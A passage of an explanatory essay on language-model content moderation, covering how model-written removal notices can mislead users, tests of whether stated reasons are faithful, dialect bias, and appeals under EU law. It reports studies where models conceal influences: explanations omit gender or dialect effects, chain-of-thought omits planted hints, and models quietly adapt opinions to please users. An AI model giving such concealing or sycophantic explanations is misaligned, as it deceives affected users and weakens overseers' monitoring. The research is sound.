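Judging whether a post breaks a rule also differs from judging whether a headline is true, because people can agree on every fact about a post and still disagree about whether it "demeans" anyone. A headline about whether Newsmax had plans to expand is either true or false, and a reader who believed the wrong answer could later find out. When an explanation changes someone's mind about a post, it may have misled them or pointed out an insult they hadn't recognized. Researchers can distinguish these cases only by using a reference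 such as an expert panel, which may also be disputed.

### Helping reviewers with hard posts

*BiasX* (2023) aimed to point out insults that people miss, and tested explanations on 454 crowdworkers acting as moderators. Each judged ten easy posts, ten with subtle prejudice, and ten that looked toxic but were harmless. An explanation named the group that a post targeted and the stereotype it implied, or gave a reason the post was harmless, such as that it "uses profanity without prejudice or hate". Some participants got explanations written by experts, some got explanations written by GPT-3.5, some saw only the name of the targeted group, and some got no help.

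The experts' explanations raised accuracy by 7.2 percentage points on the subtly prejudiced posts and by 7.7 on the harmless ones that looked toxic. GPT-3.5's explanations raised accuracy by only 2.4 points on the subtly prejudiced posts, mainly because it explained just six of the ten correctly. It wrongly described one prejudiced post as harmless, and 39.8% of the participants who read that explanation judged the post correctly, compared with 55.4% of those who had no help.

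A correct explanation could have just as large an effect. In another post, about 60% of people without help missed a stereotype about transgender people, and GPT-3.5's explanation raised accuracy by 20.5 points. These are single posts that the researchers picked as illustrations, so they don't show how strong the effects usually are. But a model's explanation can improve or worsen a reviewer's decision, depending on whether the explanation is correct.

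Participants didn't seem to notice the difference in quality. Of those who read GPT-3.5's explanations, 77.1% agreed that the explanations had made them more aware of subtle stereotypes, as did 78.1% of those who read the experts'. But participants didn't always follow the explanations. Even with the experts' explanations, which were all correct, they judged only 64% of the subtly prejudiced posts correctly.

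Current models probably explain subtle prejudice better than GPT-3.5, which is long out of date. That would make helpful explanations more common but wouldn't necessarily make people better at recognizing bad ones.

### Choosing the law that a post breaks

The newest experiment, reported in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026), tests people who report posts. Like reviewers, they have to decide which rule applies. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to let people report illegal content, and a report has to explain why the content is illegal. Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues built a copy of Facebook's reporting form for Germany and had 450 people use it on a made-up news feed. Two of the twelve posts were illegal, and participants had to pick the provision of German law that each one broke.

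A third of the participants worked without AI. Another third saw one suggested provision with a short justification. The rest saw arguments for and against several provisions, with none selected in advance. For each participant with AI help, the AI was right about one illegal post and wrong about the other. When it was wrong in the version with arguments for and against, it gave the strongest support to the wrong provision.

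| Share who chose the right provision | One suggestion with a justification | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| When the AI was right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| When the AI was wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |

Showing people arguments on both sides made them much harder to mislead, a stronger result than the similar one for exam answers. It may have slightly reduced accuracy when the AI was right, although that difference could be chance. If the figures are taken at face value, showing both sides works better overall when the AI is wrong more than about 14% of the time. At that rate, the gain from cases where the AI is wrong (28 × 0.14) roughly equals the loss from cases where it is right (4.7 × 0.86). With a more accurate AI, showing a single suggestion would do slightly better on average, but most users would still miss the AI's mistakes.

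People may have done better with the opposing arguments simply because that version of the form didn't highlight an answer, while the other version did, so the experiment doesn't show that the arguments themselves helped. The main accuracy tests compared only the two groups with AI help, so they don't show whether either kind of help was better than none.

Plausible mistakes misled people most. Participants did worst when the AI pointed to a closely related provision, such as incitement to crime instead of incitement to hatred, and best when it pointed to an irrelevant one. The mistake in the woman's notice is plausible because it applies the right rule to a word that is in her post.

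A better legal judgment didn't lead to milder penalties. When the AI mistakenly suggested too broad a provision, 91.7% of those who saw both sides chose a severe action such as removing the post, compared with 81.5% of those who saw one suggestion. This difference could be due to chance, but the results gave no sign that the arguments encouraged restraint. An explanation can improve people's judgment of a violation without improving their judgment of what the platform should do about it.

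Neither kind of help improved the participants' own written reasons. Sekwenz and colleagues found no reliable difference between the groups, although they warn in the paper's abstract that a single suggestion can make these reasons worse.

### When the reader wrote the post

The people in Wang and colleagues' study were judging one tweet by a stranger, so GPT-3's argument may have been the only information they had about what the author meant. Unlike the participants in these studies, the woman from the bus wrote the post herself, so a notice accusing her of attacking her neighbour would contradict her own memory. She also has a motive to resist the notice, since believing it means believing that she posted hate speech.

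But her notice could mislead her about the rule even though it doesn't mention her motives. She might conclude that she was right to condemn the slur but wrong to spell it out, which is false under this platform's rule.

A user who resists a moderator's explanation may still be wrong about the post. Someone who did insult a neighbour, for example, may remember the insult as a joke. If affected users resist explanations in general, a platform will find it harder to mislead them about wrongful removals but also harder to convince them about correct ones.

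Nobody seems to have tested whether users are harder to persuade about their own posts than strangers are. Danry and colleagues suggest that people who care deeply about an issue may change their beliefs less, but leave the question to future research. In their experiment, people who said they knew more about a headline's topic were more likely to believe a false headline after a deceptive explanation. Confidence may therefore not protect users from a misleading explanation, though claiming to know a topic is different from remembering why you wrote something. Students in Jones and colleagues' experiments often gave up correct answers they had felt sure about, but those were answers to quiz questions, not beliefs about their own intentions.

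The studies of real removals don't show whether an explanation changes how people judge a post either. In Foote and colleagues' experiment, some Reddit users defended their own reading of a removed comment, but the researchers did not measure whether anyone came to believe that the comment had broken a rule. People in the Twitter survey reported whether they agreed with the decision, but only once, after Twitter had acted.

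A platform that randomly assigned notices to study perceived fairness could also ask users whether they think their post broke the rule, first when it tells them of the removal and again after they read the reasons. It could ask separately whether they are willing to leave the post down, to distinguish users who believe they broke the rule from those who only accept the removal. Some users should get the questions only at the end, because people who have just said their post was fine may not want to change their answer a minute later.

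## Whether the stated reasons are the model's real reasons

Suppose the woman from the bus reposts her story with "a slur" in place of the word, and the platform removes it again. The first notice was *plausible*, because it convinced her that the word was the problem. But if something else in the post led the model to remove it, the notice was not *faithful*, because it didn't accurately report what produced the decision.

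Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, complained that researchers often confused how plausible an explanation is with how faithful it is to the model's reasoning. They gave the example of a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the judge assumes the explanation shows how the program reached its prediction, a convincing but unfaithful one may be the worst possible outcome. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) calls the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations an ethical issue, since a plausible explanation persuades people whether or not the model was right.

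Both properties are also separate from correctness, as these hypothetical cases show:

| Case | What happened | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Right decision, false reasons | A man insults his neighbour with a slur. The notice cites the slur, but the model reacted mainly to his dialect. | The removal is correct, but people who write like him may lose harmless posts. |
| Wrong decision, true reasons | The woman quotes the slur. The software left the exception for quotation out of the prompt, and the notice reports the rule as the model received it. | Anyone who compares the notice with the full rule can find the fault. |
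| Wrong decision, false but convincing reasons | The woman quotes the slur. The model would have kept the post if she had written it in standard English, but the notice cites only the slur. | The platform may correct its prompt and still remove posts like hers. |

The woman would get the same three sentences whether the software had dropped the exception or the model had reacted to her dialect, and reading them more carefully wouldn't tell her which. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that nobody should measure faithfulness by asking people to judge explanations, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge wouldn't need an explanation. They also rule out comparing explanations with human labels, because those show how a person would have decided. By that standard, the Finnish thesis that scored explanations against words marked by annotators did not measure faithfulness.

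A bad explanation can still reflect the model's real reasons. Some annotators in *Explain the Flag* remarked that the system's explanations exaggerated how toxic a text was. They were right to object, but the system also tended to flag too much, so the exaggeration may have accurately reflected how it judged posts.

An explanation can be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a program that highlights random ordinary words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with these highlights, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the program works. Similarly, the experiments in which two-sided explanations helped people catch an AI's mistakes are not evidence that those explanations gave the model's real reasons.

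### Changing one detail at a time

Researchers can test whether the stated reasons are the model's real ones, without looking inside the model, by changing the post and running the model again. If the stated reason is a slur, taking out the slur should make removal less likely. Changing something the notice leaves out, such as the poster's dialect, should have little effect.

A model can give different verdicts on the same text, so a tester would run each version many times. The rates below are invented and assume 100 runs each.

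| Version of the woman's post | Invented removal rate |
|---|---|
| Original, in her dialect | 80% |
| Slur replaced by "a slur" | 15% |
| Same content in standard English, slur included | 35% |
| Sentence condemning the slur deleted | 82% |

Replacing the slur, which the notice cites, lowers the removal rate by 65 points, so the notice is faithful in giving it as a reason. But the notice doesn't mention dialect, and changing the dialect lowers the rate by 45 points, well beyond the margin of error of about 12 points, so that omission is unfaithful. Deleting the condemnation makes no clear difference, so the notice is faithful in not mentioning it, although the model should have given it a lot of weight.

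*Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the same method with a question about two applicants for a nursing job. Across 100 trials, GPT-3.5 chose a 26-year-old woman over a 54-year-old man 74% of the time. Its explanations cited skills, character and age, but never gender. When the researchers swapped only the genders, the model chose the older candidate, now a woman, 70% of the time, and its explanations still never mentioned gender.

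They turn this comparison into a score. For each feature, they measure how far changing it shifts the model's answers, using a standard measure of the distance between two sets of probabilities. If a model removes the original post with probability *p* and the changed post with probability *q*, the effect is

q × ln(q ÷ p) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q) ÷ (1 − p)).

With the invented rates, the effects are 0.98 for the slur, 0.48 for the dialect and nearly 0 for the condemnation. Faithfulness is the correlation between these effects and how often the explanations cite each feature as a reason. If the notices always cite the slur and never the other two, the correlation is about 0.87, where 1 is perfect.

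That is a high score for a notice that hides a large effect of dialect. (Three features are too few for a reliable correlation, and the actual method pools many questions.) Matton and colleagues argue that knowing which influences the explanations hide matters at least as much as the score. In their tests, models' explanations hid the influence of social bias and of safety measures.

Changing the text has its own problems. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, a position paper on models' explanations of their own decisions, note that removing a comma can change a model's answer. A tester should therefore also make some harmless edits, such as changing "this morning" to "earlier today", and measure how much these alone change the removal rate. Models may also fill in what a tester removes. If the woman writes that a man called her neighbour a "____",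 a model can guess what kind of word is missing, as any reader can.

### Dialect and identity in hate speech decisions

The example of dialect is realistic. In *Who Speaks Matters*, Malik, Ng and colleagues (2024) had four language models classify 3,000 sentences from online forums as hateful or not. They then added the speaker's ethnicity, either by naming it ("The Indian person said") or by having a small model rewrite the sentence in a dialect, and counted how often the verdict changed.

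Naming the ethnicity changed about 2% of the verdicts of GPT-4 Turbo, the most accurate of the four models. Rewriting the sentence in a dialect changed 8 to 11%, depending on the dialect. For the older GPT-3.5, naming the ethnicity changed 10 to 13% of verdicts and rewriting the sentence changed 20 to 23%. Harmless sentences were more likely to be relabelled "hateful" with African-American or Jamaican markers than with the others.

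These figures probably overstate the effect of dialect. Some rewrites changed the meaning, such as one that turned a threat to shoot children into "a good ol' fashioned British bashing". British English also changed GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts about as often as Indian or Singaporean English did, so some of the changes may come from unusual wording in general. The phrase that names the speaker's ethnicity also turns the sentence into a quotation, so its effect may not come from ethnicity alone.

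The models in this experiment gave only a label, so the experiment shows that dialect can affect a verdict but not whether an explanation would mention dialect. Wang and Song's comparison of hateful sentences about different groups comes closer to answering that question, because their models also gave reasons, which often changed along with the verdict. However, their comparison varied the group each sentence was about rather than who appeared to have written it.

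Mothilal, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *Argument-Based Consistency in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs*, doubt that the usual tests of whether a model's stated reasons are its real ones suit toxicity. Toxicity is ambiguous, several reasons often work together, and it is hard to edit a post so that only one of them changes. Instead, they treat an explanation as an argument and check whether the model's later answers are consistent with it. They ask the model whether a post is toxic and why, then whether those reasons are enough, and finally about each reason separately.

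Only the largest of the four fairly small models tested, a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, reliably stood by its full list of reasons, doing so for over 90% of the posts. For about half of the posts, an 8-billion-parameter version output that no further reasons were needed, but it gave more at least 80% of the time. None of the four handled individual reasons as the researchers thought they should.

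The researchers expect each reason for calling a post toxic to be sufficient on its own. This seems too strict. "The post contains a slur" is a reason to suspect hate speech, but it isn't sufficient under a rule that allows quotation, so a model that treats one reason as insufficient may be reasoning well. The method also tests consistency rather than faithfulness, because a model could give the same false reason every time.

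### Planting a hint

Another test adds something that shouldn't matter and checks whether the model mentions it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, describes the steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong option, for example that a Stanford professor believes it is correct.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to that option.
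4. Check whether its explanation mentions the hint.

In moderation, the hint could be the note that comes with a complaint. A tester would show the model the woman's post alone, then with the note "reported as hate speech". If the model removes the post only when the note is included, but the removal notice mentions only the slur, the notice omits what changed the decision.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023, according to Young. They either gave models examples in which the correct answers followed a pattern, or suggested an answer and attributed it to an authority. The models' answers changed, but their written reasoning never mentioned why. This could have been a weakness of early models, which were not specially trained to reason step by step.

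In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested two models that did have such training. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so longer reasoning is not a sign of a more honest explanation.

Young extended the test to 12 open-weight models. The models switched to the hinted option in more than 10,000 answers. The share of these answers with reasoning that acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models did not consistently acknowledge hints more often. The models acknowledged the hint 79.4% of the time when it came from a stolen answer key, but only 35.5% of the time when it was a claim that they had chosen the same answer before. If this carries over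 to moderation, a model that sees an earlier verdict, whether its own or a colleague's, may follow it without mentioning it.

These higher figures don't show that models have become more faithful. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in Anthropic's study and 74.8% in Young's, possibly because Young worded the hints more explicitly and judged the answers by a looser standard. Changing the judging method also raised Young's overall average from 69.7% to 82.6%.

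An affected user reads the notice but not the reasoning behind it. In a rough keyword count, acknowledgments appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, one of OpenAI's open models, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young concludes that models systematically suppress the acknowledgment. But the prompt had asked them to select one answer, not to explain what influenced them, so many may have just been brief. A model that has to write a notice might disclose more.

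The platform might not see the model's full reasoning either. Palod and colleagues observe that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic seem to show users only a summary.

Some influences are also less likely to appear in the reasoning than others. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 current open models information about a user's views, then asked for an opinion. Among the answers that followed those views, they counted how often the reasoning stated a decision to adapt the answer. The information was either a plain summary or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer the user's views. It came either in the user's message or from a tool, a program that looks things up for the model.

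Every model stated the decision less often when it had to infer the views, or when the information came from a tool rather than a message. The gap between message and tool ranged from 8 percentage points for one model to 77 for another. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably narrow this gap.

A moderation model would have to infer an author's background from dialect, and it might get the author's profile or past posts from a tool. The models' reasoning in this experiment was least informative under these conditions. However, the models were adapting their opinions to please a user, and a moderator has no reason to please the author of a post.

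*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) disputes the logic of the hint test, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For instance, the note "reported as hate speech" could prompt a model to reread the post and find a slur it had missed. A removal notice that cites only the slur would then be incomplete, but it would still name one cause of the removal. The objection is weaker when the unmentioned influence is dialect, because dialect is not a legitimate reason to remove a post.

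The test may also become harder to run. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all described their newest models' reasoning as harder to monitor.

### Predicting what the model will do next

Studies of hints look for failures. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, ask instead how much an explanation reveals. If it is faithful, someone who reads it should be better at predicting how the model will decide similar cases. The researchers measure the improvement as a share of the largest possible one:

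gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without).

Suppose the woman's friend guesses which of 100 similar posts the platform will remove. If he gets 80 right without seeing her notice and 85 after reading it, his errors fall from 20 to 15, so the gain is 25%.

The study covered 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and 7,000 pairs of similar cases about subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. Five other models used each model's explanation of its answer in one case to predict its answer in the similar case. Explanations improved the predictions for every model, with gains between 11% and 37%, so they contain some information about how the models decide. But between 5% and 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five predicting models got the similar case wrong.

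GPT-5.2 gave a misleading explanation in a case about a self-driving car. If the car continued straight, it would kill four men, and if it swerved, it would kill four women. The model chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, which would again kill the men. Anyone relying on the stated principle would have predicted that it would continue. Hidden bias was not the usual problem, though. In predictions of income, for example, explanations were more often misleading when the cases differed in education or occupation than in sex or race.

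Explanations from the model that made the decision were also more useful than those from other models that had given the same answer, even stronger ones. This bears on whether models have special knowledge of their own decisions. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that models have no access to the processes behind their answers, so introspection is unlikely. A model could lack that access and still give useful hints about its habits. But if its explanation were only a good guess at how someone might justify the answer, a stronger model should be able to guess equally well. Platforms that have one model decide and another explain may therefore give users less useful reasons, although this study did not involve moderating posts.

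In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) had people predict GPT-4's answers to variations on yes-or-no questions. For example, a question about whether a cheetah could outrun a car was changed to ask about a sports car. Explanations made people's predictions more accurate. When other models made the predictions, explanations written after the answer helped about as much as step-by-step reasoning written before it. Post-hoc explanations therefore have some value for predicting what a model will do next.

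### Seeing one explanation or several

Affected users normally see a single notice, and an experiment suggests that this makes false reasons hard to spot. Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024) asked 99 people to imagine they were news reporters choosing headlines with help from an AI in *Why Would You Suggest That?*. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the suggestions. Some came with no explanation, some with an ordinary one, and some with one that the researchers had told the model to make false.

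Participants first rated each response separately, including how much they agreed with the statement "I trust this assistant". Most agreed somewhat or strongly, and agreement did not differ significantly between the types of response (p = 0.60). When participants then ranked groups of responses by trustworthiness, they placed the deliberately false explanations below the ordinary ones.

Sharma and colleagues suggest that people can identify misleading replies when comparing them, but not in isolation. The ranking doesn't quite show that, because the researchers only assumed that the ordinary explanations were faithful. Participants could also have preferred those explanations because they were more plausible, since a model that has to invent a false reason may write a less convincing one. The equal ratings don't prove equal trust either. When most people agree with everything on a five-point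 scale, there is little room for differences. Ranking forces people to find differences, even ones that might not affect what they do.

Comparing notices also wouldn't show the woman whether hers gave the model's real reasons. Two polished explanations of the same removal could both leave out her dialect, even if it influenced the decision.

### Whether a justification is enough

One reply is that a notice doesn't need to describe the model's computation. Judges explain their rulings in written opinions and aren't expected to record everything they thought. Human moderators may also remove a post on a first impression and then look up the rule. On this view, whether a post should be removed depends on whether the reasons in the notice justify it, regardless of how the model reached its decision.

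Herrewijnen and colleagues partly agree. They suggest treating a model's explanations as arguments for people to evaluate before making the final decision themselves. But they also say that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. These positions are compatible if a reviewer decides after weighing the model's arguments, because the reviewer's decision doesn't depend on where the arguments came from. They are harder to reconcile when the model has already removed the post.

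Jacovi and Goldberg call perfect faithfulness a "unicorn" and want researchers to ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given use. A user might need the notice for at least three purposes.

A justification that states the whole rule can be enough for a user to get a wrongly removed post restored. She can point to the exception that covers her post, and a reviewer who decides on the stated reasons can restore it without knowing why the model removed it. But if the same model reconsiders the post and originally removed it because of her dialect, refuting the stated reason may change nothing. The platform's engineers also need to know the real cause, because adding the exception to the prompt won't remove a bias against a dialect.

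A user who wants to avoid another removal needs a notice that helps her predict what the model will do. With the invented rates, replacing the slur would cut the woman's risk of removal from 80% to 15%, so her notice would be useful even though it leaves out the dialect. It would be bad guidance if the model also removed harmless posts in that dialect. A justification helps users avoid removals only if the model regularly decides as the justification implies. Likewise, a court's written opinion would be a poor guide to the law if judges ignored it in the next case.

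Even a good justification does very little to help a user detect discrimination. The slur is in the post and the rule restricts slurs, so the notice gives the woman no reason to suspect that her dialect affected the decision. If it did, she would learn that from a fully faithful notice, but the tests with hints and inferred views suggest that she shouldn't count on getting one.

People hide their biases too, or don't know about them, so claims of discrimination often depend on comparing how an employer or official treated similar people. A model is easier to test this way than a human moderator, because a platform can give it the same post 100 times in each of two dialects without one run influencing the next. Outside researchers could do the same if they had access to the model, the prompt and the rule.

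The woman could try a crude version herself by reposting the story in standard English. But she would get one result instead of 100, which could easily be due to chance, and she would risk a second violation on her account.

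## Acceptance, appeals and the legitimacy of the decision

A decision is *legitimate* if people have good reason to accept it, and it has *perceived legitimacy* if they think they do. User surveys measure only perceived legitimacy, and a decision can have one without the other. Suppose a platform removed posts by tossing a coin and had a language model write a polished reason for each removal. Many users might accept the removals, but they would have no good reason to. A man who insulted his neighbour can also reject a careful decision that he has good reason to accept.

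People can have reason to accept a wrong decision for a while. They usually have reason to obey a court's mistaken ruling, for example, if the hearing was fair and they can appeal. Similarly, the woman from the bus might reasonably leave her post down while a reviewer looks at it again. But this reason for accepting a wrong removal is much weaker if the appeal is a formality, or if the notice convinces her that she has no grounds to appeal.

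### Good reasons where there is no right answer

Huang (2024) argues in *Content Moderation by LLM* that researchers pay too much attention to whether models decide correctly. Huang divides moderation into easy and hard cases. Easy cases have clear answers, and Huang thinks platforms should decide them accurately, quickly and openly. A case is hard if its facts are complicated, the rule is vague, two rules conflict, or following the letter of a rule would defeat its purpose.

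One of Huang's examples is the "Napalm Girl" photograph from the Vietnam War, which shows a naked child running from an attack. Facebook removed it under its rule against child nudity and later restored it because of its historical importance. Reasonable people, including judges, can disagree about such cases. Huang counted 43 free speech rulings by the US Supreme Court from a 20-year period, and 26 included a dissent. If a case has no agreed answer, accuracy can't make the decision legitimate. According to Huang, legitimacy then depends on giving good reasons and letting users take part.

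Huang therefore thinks that models are more useful for explaining decisions than for making them. They could also pick out hard cases for people to decide, give reviewers background, and discuss decisions with users. Part of the argument is that models are too slow and expensive to decide easy cases, but that claim is now dated, since Meta is already handing much of its enforcement to models.

The woman's case should be easy because the rule has an exception that covers her post. By Huang's standard, the platform should have decided it accurately, and a good explanation can't make up for getting it wrong. But Huang's system also has to identify which cases are hard, for example by checking how confident the model is, and Wang and Song found that a confident model can be wrong.

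Huang's evidence also tends to concern perceived legitimacy. In support of explanations, Huang cites the finding that users who receive them have fewer posts removed later, which shows compliance. Huang adds that imperfect explanations can still leave users "generally satisfied", but a user can be satisfied with a false explanation. Huang accepts that a convincing but misleading explanation is not a valid justification and suggests that regulators could give users a right to contest it, but users would first have to suspect that it was misleading.

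The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) is more worried about models and starts from human rights law. Its report *Algorithmic Gatekeepers* (Wisniak, 2025) argues that platforms shouldn't rely on language models to decide what people may say, because the models misread irony and reclaimed slurs, and their mistakes fall disproportionately on marginalized groups. Better notices would not change who bears those mistakes. Huang shares the concern about who suffers from errors, and notes that even 99.99% accuracy would be troubling if minorities bore most of the remaining mistakes.

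Wisniak also warns of an "algorithmic monoculture". Most platforms adapt one of a few large models, so a bias in one model can spread to many platforms. If the woman lost her post because of her dialect, she might lose posts on the next platform for the same reason. An appeal would help little if the same model handled it.

ECNL and Huang largely agree about what models are good for. ECNL's *Algorithmic gatekeepers*, a summary of the research, lists clearer explanations and faster appeals among the most promising uses. But Wisniak points out that even the company running a model may not know why it made a decision. If another company supplied the model, users may also struggle to find out who is responsible for a mistake.

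Wisniak and Huang both want people to make the final decision in difficult cases. A reviewer would then weigh the model's reasons before deciding, rather than the reasons being used to justify a decision already made. Wisniak's conclusions rest on legal analysis and a review of over 200 papers, and neither Wisniak nor Huang tested how users respond.

### How a convincing notice could hide mistakes

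The worry about appeals is an argument with three premises:

1. Convincing reasons lead more users to accept wrong decisions.
2. Users who accept a decision don't appeal.
3. Platforms find their wrong decisions through appeals.

If all three are true, convincing explanations leave more mistakes uncorrected. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a platform removes 1,000 posts, 100 of them wrongly. Whether or not the removal was correct, 20% of users appeal after a form letter and 10% appeal after a convincing explanation. Reviewers restore every wrongly removed post they see and no others.

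| Notice | Appeals | Posts restored | Wrong removals left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form letter | 200 | 20 | 80 |
| Convincing explanation | 100 | 10 | 90 |

This would look like progress in the platform's own statistics. Successful appeals would fall from 2% of removals to 1%, suggesting half as many mistakes, although 10% of removals are wrong in both cases. The share of appeals that succeed would stay at 10%, so it would not reveal the problem either.

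Real reviewers also miss mistakes. More generally,

wrong removals left = wrong removals × (1 − appeal rate × share of appealed mistakes that reviewers correct).

If 20% of users appeal and reviewers correct only half of the mistakes they see, then out of 100 wrong removals, 10 are reversed and 90 remain. An explanation that misled reviewers into missing half of the mistakes would leave as many wrong removals in place as one that halved the number of appeals.

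The main objection to the first premise is that a specific reason may show a user what to contest. *Content Moderation Futures* (Blackwell, 2025) notes that people often first encounter a platform's rules when they have broken one. If the woman's notice had quoted the whole rule, she would have learned about the exception for quotation. Suppose such notices led 30% of users whose posts were wrongly removed to appeal, but only 5% of the others. Reviewers would get 75 appeals and restore 30 posts, and 70 wrong removals would stand. That is a better result than with the form letter, and reviewers would do less than half the work. A convincing notice is therefore a problem mainly when it convinces by leaving something out.

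The second premise is close to true by definition if accepting a removal means leaving the post down. But many users who reject a decision don't appeal either, because it takes effort or seems hopeless. If only 2% of users appealed after a form letter, halving that rate would leave one more mistake uncorrected among the 100. Some users who believe the notice appeal anyway, hoping for leniency.

One objection to the third premise is that a platform can look for mistakes without waiting for appeals. An expert panel that checked 400 randomly chosen removals could estimate an error rate of 10% to within about 3 percentage points. But this check would restore the woman's post only if the post was in the sample. The check would help other users in her position if the platform traced the mistake to a missing exception, corrected the prompt and rechecked its earlier removals.

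The experiments on exam answers and headlines give mixed evidence on the first premise, but their participants were not judging removals of their own posts. A platform could test the whole argument by randomly assigning notices and recording who appeals. Its expert panel would have to check removals that nobody appealed, because mistakes among them would otherwise stay hidden.

### What happens when people appeal

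Offering an appeal doesn't necessarily make a decision seem fairer. *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants* (Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios, 2020) reports a large online experiment on different forms of appeal against automated moderation, none of which improved perceived fairness. However, the cases were hypothetical, and the decision stayed unfavourable whatever participants wrote. An appeal that can succeed might make decisions seem fairer.

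*AppealMod* (Atreja, Im and colleagues, 2023) discusses the experiment and reports that people used their appeals to defend themselves and add context, and often asked for a human to review the case. But many didn't know what to say or how to persuade a moderator. An explanation could help by naming the fact that decided the case, which would give them something to answer.

Atreja and colleagues ran an experiment on real appeals in r/pics, a picture-sharing Reddit community with over 29 million members. Over four months in 2022, they randomly split 880 users appealing permanent bans into two groups. Half of the appeals went straight to the volunteer moderators. For the other half, a bot first sent the user a form, and moderators saw the appeal only if the user completed it. Users had to describe the rule they had broken, explain their behaviour, say what they might do differently, and judge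 which of five comments the community should allow.

| | No form | Form |
|---|---|---|
| People who appealed | 438 | 442 |
| Appeals that moderators saw | 438 | 131 |
| Appeals that moderators granted | 48 | 42 |

The form cut the moderators' queue by 70% and kept most of the abuse out of it. Google's Perspective program classified the first messages of 57 people in the form group as toxic, and only 5 of them completed the form. Of the 311 people who gave up, 259 had not written a toxic first message, so Atreja and colleagues go too far when they conclude that the people who gave up were either insincere or toxic. Some may have struggled with a form in English, as the researchers acknowledge.

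The difference in granted appeals is also less certain than it looks. For a group of this size, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 24 fewer granted appeals with the form to 11 more. The form may therefore have stopped nobody from winning an appeal, or stopped about half of those who would have won.

A granted appeal also doesn't always mean that the ban was a mistake. Moderators told the researchers that they were more likely to reinstate people who apologized and less likely to reinstate those who blamed the moderators. The woman from the bus might therefore do better by showing remorse than by pointing to the exception. She would also struggle to say which rule she had broken, because she hadn't broken one. Still, moderators said that talking to banned users sometimes revealed their own errors, such as a joke they had missed, which gives some support to the premise that appeals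 expose mistakes.

In the experiment, 70% of users never finished the appeal form, though those who did took a median of under five minutes. If so little effort can stop people from appealing, a notice that makes them slightly less sure of their case might too. The experiment didn't test whether convincing notices reduce appeals, because it changed the appeals process and not the explanation for the ban.

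An explanation can only have this effect if people read it. In a three-week trial before the experiment, 34 people completed the form, and 11 of them said they didn't know why they had been banned, although the ban message gave the reason. Some may have been pretending. If many users do skip even a short reason, then tailored explanations, whether excellent or misleading, will influence fewer people than intended.

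Interviews give a bleaker picture of appeals on larger platforms. For *‘Dysfunctional’ appeals and failures of algorithmic justice in Instagram and TikTok*, Are (2024) interviewed people who had lost content or accounts, including activists, sex workers and sex educators. They found the platforms' automated appeals opaque and unjust, and transgender users and sex workers faced particular barriers to getting their accounts back. The interviews can't show how common these experiences are, but the interviewees had lost real content or accounts, unlike the participants in Vaccaro and colleagues' experiment. Their experiences also suggest another reason not to treat a low appeal rate as a sign of acceptance, because users who have been through such an appeal may not bother to appeal again.

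### What EU law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act gives affected users a right to reasons and a right to complain. Under Article 17, a platform that restricts a user's content must send a statement of reasons that covers:

- what the platform did, such as removing the post or making it less visible
- the facts and circumstances it relied on
- whether it used automated means to find the content or make the decision
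- the law or the platform rule it relied on, and why the content conflicts with it
- how the user can contest the decision.

The information must be clear, easy to understand, and as precise and specific as reasonably possible. It must also let the user effectively contest the decision. The woman's three-sentence notice would fall short on its own because it mentions neither the automated decision nor any way to complain.

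Article 20 requires all but the smallest platforms to accept complaints free of charge for at least six months. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on these complaints, and platforms may not make them solely by automated means. A model may therefore remove the woman's post by itself but may not reject her complaint by itself. How much this protects her depends on what the supervision involves. An employee who reads the post and the full rule may notice the exception, but one who reads only the model's account of the case probably won't.

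Platforms must also send their statements of reasons to a public database. *Linking Transparency and Accountability* (Esser and Spanakis, 2025) collected about 1.2 billion of TikTok's entries and found that ten stock explanations covered over 85% of them. Legal research assistants then rated 100 different statements on scales from 1 to 4. The average was 3.40 for clarity but only 2.20 for detail, which included how well the statement explained why the content broke the rule. A statement can therefore be easy to read and still give users little information about their own case.

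The assistants found almost no information in these entries about how to contest a decision. But they rated only what TikTok sent to the database, and the notice a user sees may include more, such as an appeal button.

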